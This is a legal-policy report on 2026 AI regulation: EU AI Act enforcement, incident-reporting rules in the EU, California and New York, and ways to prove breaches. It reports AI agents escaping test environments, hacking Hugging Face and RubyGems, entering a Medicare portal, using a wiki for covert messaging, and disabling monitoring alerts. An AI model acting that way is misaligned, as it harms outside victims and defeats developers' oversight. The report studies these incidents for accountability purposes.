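In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before a final decision, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach (one that appears real on first examination), which is a much lower standard of proof than a final decision needs. This could be the most useful power when an authority has worrying test results but no agreed estimate of the risk, although a developer would contest a ban based on provisional evidence.

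Enforcement requires staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 staff when its powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month, but sources disagree about the date. Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had been sent requests.

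Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but that title doesn't make it optional for the companies to answer. Mondaq explains that the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline to answer, from requests by formal decision. That distinction is part of the rules on AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. For models, Article 91 makes no such distinction and says the provider "shall supply" the information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

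Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal discussions with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead describes more than 30 companies answering questions about safety and security. Since the Commission hasn't named the recipients, outsiders can't tell how many companies received each set. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

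Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to both companies after their models broke into outside organisations during tests. The Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had said in September that providers should get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

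Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating the two companies, which is true in the ordinary sense of the word. But a request for information doesn't establish a breach or open the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. By early December 2026 the Commission appeared to have published no fine, order or finding of breach against any provider of a general-purpose model.

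### Models that nobody has released

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

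Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less certain. He sees the Act as product legislation built around the moment of sale, and thinks that applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

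The wording of Article 55 supports the European Commission's position, because it requires developers to mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its use. That would be hard to do without precautions before release. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also draws on a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The recital generally exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but not to override its articles.

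The Commission told Soares that the duty to mitigate applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. An unnamed official, however, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

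The two statements are compatible if the duty exists from the start of training and the Commission chooses to wait for an effect in Europe. But if the duty doesn't exist before release, an escape can't easily create it, because nobody has put the escaped model on the market.

The Commission's case is strongest where the developer has already released some version of the model. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything built from one main training run as the same model. On that view, an unreleased version of a released model is already on the market, and Article 2(8) no longer exempts tests of it. The case is weakest for a new model that the developer never offers in Europe.

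A court might still interpret the Act broadly because of its purpose, as the English judges did when they treated a chicken coop on wheels as a vehicle. But if the Commission tried to fine a developer, the developer could reply that it could not have foreseen this interpretation when specialists disagreed about it. The *Soros* judgment suggests that an experienced company can't rely on the lack of a precedent alone, but an express exemption for testing gives the developer a better argument than Soros had.

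The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models matters less for requests for information, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models in Europe and the AI Office can ask how they secure and test those models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that withdrawing a model may not help much, because the company can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He wanted regulators to specify precautions for future tests, such as limits on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

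### The American investigations

American authorities can use laws that weren't written for AI, so they don't have to decide when a model reaches the market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny also cites an Axios report that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for evidence) about safety incidents.

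The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can't enforce SB 53 or the other state laws. It would probably rely on the ban on unfair practices that it used against Wyndham, so a successful case might end in an order about future tests rather than a fine. After *LabMD*, the FTC would be wise to make the order name specific precautions, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet.

A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the Hugging Face intrusion broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The main offences in that law apply only to someone who acted knowingly and without permission, so a judge may have to decide whose knowledge counts when an AI agent breaks in during a test that its developer thought was isolated. Neither the suit nor the federal investigation appeared to have produced a ruling by early December.

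## Which AI incidents must be reported, and what did the cases of 2026 show?

Developers told the European Commission about some of the 2026 incidents before the public knew of them, but said nothing about others until outsiders found them. Whether that silence broke the law depends on how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it. Legislators mostly wrote their definitions of reportable incidents with deaths, injuries and very large losses in mind, and nobody has shown that any of these incidents caused such harm.

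### The EU's definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

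- a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, or of its management, that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act doesn't even define "incident", as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges. That guidance concerns a parallel duty for high-risk systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that it doesn't address Article 55.

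The AI Act's definition covers only harm that has happened, while NIS2 also covers incidents "capable of causing" harm. If staff remove an AI agent from a hospital's control systems before it causes harm, the hospital may therefore have to report the intrusion under NIS2, while the agent's developer may have nothing to report under the AI Act.

### The Code's deadlines and near misses

"Without undue delay" leaves the deadline open, so Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for developers that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

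| Harm | One of the Act's four kinds? | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not by itself | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published the AI Office's standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious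 incidents*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The five-day deadline, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists, causes most of the legal uncertainty. A cyberattack can happen without causing any of the Act's four harms, so a signatory may have promised to report breaches that the Act doesn't cover.

The Code also refers to near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company, a signatory must consider serious incidents and near misses when identifying systemic risks. It must also reassess its safety framework if these events suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, and it may have to update its model report. The AI Office might therefore learn of a near miss from an updated model report even if the developer never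 owed an incident report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
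- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers an event in which nobody suffers harm. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. If researchers ask a model to try to fool its monitor and it succeeds, the developer does not have to report it. The exclusion probably would not apply if a model fooled its developer's monitor during a hacking test, because that test is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

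A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident, but it applies only from January 2027, so it doesn't cover the 2026 cases. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have covered some near misses.

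### What the developers knew, and when

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Authority told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | Probably no formal EU report by 18 September | OpenAI confirmed a news report on 5 September |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 11 May | Not public | No formal EU report by 18 September | Outside researchers, 11 September |
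| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Australian agency, 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, before disclosure | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July | European Commission, before disclosure | Anthropic, 30 July |

In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language website as a message board. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that researchers found the agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, which distributes software components to programmers. RubyGems' operator closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site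 but described their tasks as benign.

In the Medicare case, an agent retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, except for the date of the public announcement, 21 July, which comes from the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

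Anthropic found its three cases by searching its test records in July. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests dated back to April. The next day, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, The Indian Express reported. The official expected more information from the companies before deciding whether to "follow up more formally", so these early contacts may not have been formal Article 55 reports. Anthropic announced its fourth case, from January, on 9 September.

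Other developers have had similar cases. According to Soares, Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test.

### Did OpenAI report the wiki?

Two accounts contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 8 September, Hennis wrote that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed receiving OpenAI's serious incident report about it. Regnier reportedly added that such reports are "not just a tick-box". Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. It linked to Euractiv's own article about the same "tick-box" warning.

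Euractiv is the better source because it asked the Commission directly about OpenAI's reporting and relied on its own earlier coverage. Hennis may have confused the wiki incident with the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had reported. As of 18 September, OpenAI had therefore most likely filed a formal report on Hugging Face, but not on the wiki or RubyGems. It may have sent further reports since then.

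In the RubyGems case, the Commission's spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares, citing Euractiv, calls that report "required under the AI Act". Euractiv's opening sentence also suggests that the rules required one, but the article then says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The Commission's confirmation that there was no report is not a finding that OpenAI had to file one.

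### The narrow and the broad reading

The argument for a narrow duty starts from the four harms, which Hennis (2026) applied to the wiki in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Only serious harm to property was arguable, and agents posting messages on a dormant site fell well short of it.

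The Act's text supports this reading. The legislature could have included potential harm, as it did in NIS2, and it chose words such as "serious" and "irreversible" that exclude minor or temporary damage. A voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the four in the Act. If the Commission fined a developer for not reporting a cyberattack that caused none of the four, the developer could also object that it had no fair notice of a duty to report it.

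A broader reading relies on the Act's purpose and some of its less restrictive words. The harm may be indirect, "property" could include computer systems and data, and the fundamental-rights category doesn't contain the word "serious". The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so an intrusion that led to a breach of data-protection obligations might qualify even if it affected few people. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* also shows that the drafters had in mind incidents during "the development or use of the model". This supports reporting accidents in testing, but it would not settle the separate dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models.

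The Code also supports the broad reading, although it isn't decisive. OpenAI promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected the Commission to want a report of one. Breaching the Code does not in itself breach the Act, but a signatory that ignores Commitment 9 can't cite the Code as proof that it complied with Article 55.

The two readings differ less in these cases than the headlines suggest. In the clearest case, Hugging Face, agents compromised part of another company's infrastructure over about two and a half days. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

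RubyGems is a harder case. The four-day halt to registrations was reversible, and nobody has published the cost of the clean-up. The researchers also alleged that agents had tried to steal users' credentials, but it is unclear whether the attempt succeeded, and OpenAI says it could not confirm the allegation. Under the Act's wording alone, either side could win a dispute over whether the incident had to be reported. Under the Code, an attack that put more than 500 malicious files on a public registry looks like a serious cybersecurity breach.

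The Medicare incident probably wasn't a serious incident under the Act. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and that the Australian government called the impact relatively minor. The agent did enter a government system without authorisation, so a signatory reading the Code cautiously might still report it. The wiki seems to be below the threshold on either reading, unless new facts emerge.

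Anthropic's cases are closer to RubyGems than to the wiki, because its models reached company data and ran malicious software on outside systems. Anthropic briefed the Commission anyway, so the disagreement over the threshold had less effect in its cases. By early December, the Commission had not published an interpretation that would settle any of these cases.

### Can the Commission fine omissions from before August 2026?

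The duty to report has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The provision on fines also took effect only then. Suppose a developer learned of a serious incident in May 2026 and reported it in July, far too late. The breach would have ended before the provision on fines took effect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, so the Commission would probably lose if it tried to fine the developer for the delay.

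If the developer still hadn't reported the incident in September, the Commission could argue that the breach continued after 2 August. Missing the right moment to report does not obviously end the duty, and the regulator still needs the information. No court has yet decided whether a failure to report under Article 55 is a continuing breach. The developer would reply that the breach was complete once "undue delay" had passed, and that the Commission was calling it a continuing breach to get round the ban on retroactive penalties.

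The date of discovery can make this argument unnecessary. If a developer first learned in August of something its agents did in May, its duty to report arose when the Commission could already enforce it. OpenAI had confirmed the RubyGems incident by 11 September. Five days from then is 16 September, and on 18 September Euractiv reported that the AI Office still had no formal report. If the incident met the threshold, at least part of the failure to report therefore came after the Commission gained its powers. The same is true of the wiki, although OpenAI has a much better argument that it never had to report that.

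### The same cases under California law

Losing control of a model does not by itself make an incident reportable under SB 53. The Hugging Face, RubyGems, wiki and Medicare incidents caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply to them. To use it, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they got past a technical barrier, and that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

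A disclosure OpenAI made in early October fits the category better. The company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' account of California's later lawsuit. Because the agents were already in use, the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. An episode with no outside victim may therefore fit California's reporting requirement better than an attack on another company. The state would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed method for measuring it.

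Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported any of this to the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

SB 53's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and discovery is expensive. OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Two days of that search cost as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident, so a developer that cared only about the penalty would not search. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents, including in news reports and research papers.

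### OpenAI writes its own standard

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend. On 16 September it announced its own framework and disclosed further cases. According to news coverage quoted in an Australian official's email, OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

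The framework covers events that the AI Act leaves out, and it sets a deadline in days where the Act requires only that reports be made "without undue delay". If the 12-day period had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency.

However, OpenAI decides how much investigation an incident needs and when it is ready for disclosure. A company could meet every deadline and still delay disclosing an incident for months by investigating it slowly. No authority has to approve the framework or check that OpenAI follows it. If OpenAI publicly promised to disclose incidents and then didn't, a consumer-protection agency might call the promise deceptive, but it would first have to learn of the undisclosed incident.

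Fast publication can also do harm. The Medicare portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had published the details in the meantime, anyone could have tried to repeat the intrusion. Australian officials wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without their consent. A confidential report to the victim and an authority avoids this danger, and publication can follow once the victim has fixed the weakness.

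### A warning to a public inbox

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released on 23 November. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It waited 29 days before writing to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and sent the message to an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

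The government caused part of that delay. Australia had no obvious equivalent of the AI Office for the company to contact, and OpenAI's staff contacted the people they thought of as their technical counterparts. A law could have shortened both parts of the delay by naming an authority to receive the report and setting a deadline for sending it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Commitment 9 and NIS2 both address the problem of incomplete facts by allowing a brief early report and fuller ones later.

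Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. This is the best argument for requiring developers to report incidents. Reporting duties for infrastructure usually fall on the victim, but a victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. It also may not be able to tell that an AI agent was responsible, while the developer has the agent's records.

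OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, and attributes the improvement to real-time monitoring during tests. By the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Australian government is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which Kwon supported, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

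### California demands the full list

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and widened it to others. At the end of September he announced a subpoena for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the state's demands mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singles it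 out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested either account.

The 80 incidents may not all have been reportable. Some may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and the complaint's phrase "lost control" has no agreed threshold. But without a description of each incident, neither the state nor anyone else can tell which ones met SB 53's definition. A log of every loss of control, like the record of all data breaches that the GDPR requires, would let an authority check how the developer classified each one.

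Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which don't require him to prove a critical safety incident. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more to the company.

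## How can a breach be proved without measuring the risk?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws under which it doesn't matter whether an incident showed an increased catastrophic risk, a question that is hard to answer. Authorities that enforce a proportionality duty can likewise prove a breach without measuring the risk, in six ways. They can show that a firm never assessed its risk properly, broke its own published plan, did less than comparable firms, couldn't justify a choice that the law required it to justify, crossed a fixed threshold such as a compute level, or disobeyed a specific order. Each of these is easier to prove than the size of the risk, but each also gives firms a way to look compliant without becoming safer.

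### No adequate assessment

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways to regulate a firm. A government can prescribe equipment, such as a particular chimney filter, prescribe a result, such as an emissions limit, or require the firm to analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Prescribing equipment suits industries where firms are alike and technology is stable, and prescribing results works when officials can measure them cheaply. When neither condition holds, a planning duty may be the best option left. Frontier AI seems to meet neither condition, since its methods change every few months and its worst harms haven't happened.

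American meat and poultry plants have had such a duty since the late 1990s. A plant must identify where contamination could occur at each stage of production, set limits at the points where it can control that contamination, and keep records. An inspector who finds that the plant left out a hazard can prove a breach without knowing how many people the omission would make ill. In 2000 and 2001, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44 of them. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42.

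The department already had inspectors in every plant. But they were used to examining carcasses by sight and smell, and typically knew too little about microbes to judge a hazard analysis. They could tell whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI regulator without its own evaluators would have the same trouble, and developers would have moved on to new models long before a five-year review was finished.

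Planning duties seem to change what firms do. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that introduced them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she found that plants with a planning duty made larger reductions in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released than plants without one, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

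The plants reported their own releases, so the figures call for some caution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that firms report, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. Another important difference between chemicals and AI is that a factory that studies its use of solvents may find that it can save money by buying less. In Massachusetts, where firms had to write plans but not carry them out, about 80% of surveyed plants told researchers that they had carried out at least some of their projects. An AI developer that studies its biology filter is less likely to find that a better one pays for itself.

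### What the Commission proved against Temu

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess "systemic risks" diligently and reduce them. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had not done this for illegal products. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million, then the largest fine under the DSA according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*.

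The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods. It also had not properly considered how its recommendation system and its promotions by influencers could spread these goods.

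An official can find the first and third faults by reading the assessment. The second required outside evidence, so the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. The Commission had to show that dangerous toys were common, but it did not have to estimate how many children they would injure.

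This is only partly encouraging for the AI Office. If a developer's assessment claimed that a model couldn't help a beginner plan an experiment, the Office could test the model and show that the claim was wrong. It couldn't test whether the developer had underestimated the chance of an epidemic, because a laboratory can't measure that chance.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment under the DSA, not its current systems (Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*). A frontier developer could make the same complaint about its first few risk reports. The complaint has some force against a finding that an estimate was too low, but very little against a finding that the company ignored evidence about its own service, because a company doesn't need a precedent to know that its risk assessment should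 be about its own service.

The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned more precise duties. The Commission found that X's blue tick misled users because anyone could buy one, that its archive of advertisements lacked required information, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. An official can open the archive and see whether it names who paid for an advertisement.

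X's fine, for breaching precise duties, came almost two years after the Commission opened proceedings, while Temu's, for inadequate risk assessment, came after 19 months. Two cases are weak evidence that precise duties are no quicker to enforce, and when the Commission fined X, it was still investigating how X handled the risk of illegal content, the part of the case most like Temu's. But inadequate assessment is now an established ground for a large penalty, and Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that the Commission has examined Meta's assessments in a similar way.

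### Breaking its own plan

A thorough assessment is not much use if the firm ignores it. SB 53 therefore penalises a large frontier developer for breaking its own published framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state has to prove what the developer promised in its framework and what it did.

Even this can be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" hacking capability, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and was meant to require those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

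This argument was about the meaning of a passage OpenAI wrote, so nobody had to estimate the chance of a cyberattack. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but in penalty cases they tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. A developer with a vague framework may therefore be safer from prosecution than one with a clear framework. California appears to have published no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

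Enforcing plans also discourages firms from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm that studies its hazards has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that would earn it $1 million. It also has a 10% chance of finding one that would benefit only the public, which the regulator would force it to carry out at a cost of $2 million. On average, the firm would gain $100,000 from the findings and lose $200,000, so it is better off not doing the study, even if the study itself is free. If the regulator never enforced the results, the firm would do any study that cost less than $100,000.

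A law can require the study, but it can't easily make the firm write down everything it finds. A firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if the remedy is expensive. The regulator most needs the firm's expertise for those hidden hazards.

### Promising less

The easiest way for a developer to avoid breaking a promise is to withdraw it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development of a model if the company couldn't make it adequately safe. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, noted that version 2.1 already contained an exception, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached or neared the same level of capability without them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. The company would no longer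 pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. It also wanted to separate what it could do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. These are serious reasons, and they concern competition rather than fear of a fine. There is no good evidence that SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, led Anthropic to drop the pledge. But the decision affects what California can enforce, because nobody can penalise Anthropic for failing to keep a pledge it no longer makes.

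SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This exposes the developer to criticism, but the state can't reject the new version for being poorly justified.

A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum content. Ayobami proposes common risk levels, each with examples of what a model at that level can do and fixed actions a developer must take when its model reaches it. He compares this with American bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks invented the economic scenarios they used to test their resilience. Under a law passed in 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios and the banks worked out the effects with their own models. An AI regulator could similarly choose which dangers every developer must test for, without designing each test itself. It would still have to decide where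 each level begins, and it has no equivalent of a past recession on which to base that decision.

### Doing less than comparable firms

British safety inspectors already compare firms with established good practice. To do this for frontier AI, an authority would have to prove what other developers do, that their models are similar enough to compare, and that the accused developer did less. Much of this information is confidential, but an authority that asks several developers the same questions can make the comparison itself. The AI Office's requests in August 2026 about security, outside testing and monitoring would be a good start.

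But developers may not have a common practice. Ayobami observes that Meta's framework required safeguards only once a model had every capability needed for a particular threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had some of them. Practices can also slip, because each omission makes the next one look more normal. He criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits, despite a commitment to publish such information. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

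A court can find a company in breach even when its whole industry is lax, as the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Only one line of tugs supplied its crews with receivers, and the owner could fairly say that most of the industry did without. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires.

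In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state went further. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had it. A 32-year-old woman lost much of her sight after her doctors followed that practice. The court held the doctors negligent because the test was simple, harmless and cheap.

Both precautions were inexpensive, and anyone could understand how they worked. A court would probably use the same reasoning to find against a developer that left its test machines connected to the internet because everyone else did. That reasoning would be much weaker for a safeguard that costs €20 million and might achieve nothing, because the judge would have to compare cost with benefit and would need the missing figures to do so. Both cases were also claims for compensation, whereas a developer facing a fine could also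 argue that it had no fair notice of a standard that nobody in its industry met.

### Justify the choice or lose

British employers have to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. A milder version of this rule shifts only part of the burden of proof. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes detailed, non-binding guidance for American seafood processors. A processor may control a hazard another way, but it must then establish scientifically that its method is adequate, as Coglianese and Lazer explain. The authority has to show only that the firm departed from the guidance and that its justification is missing or poor. The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for developers that follow neither the Code of Practice nor an official standard.

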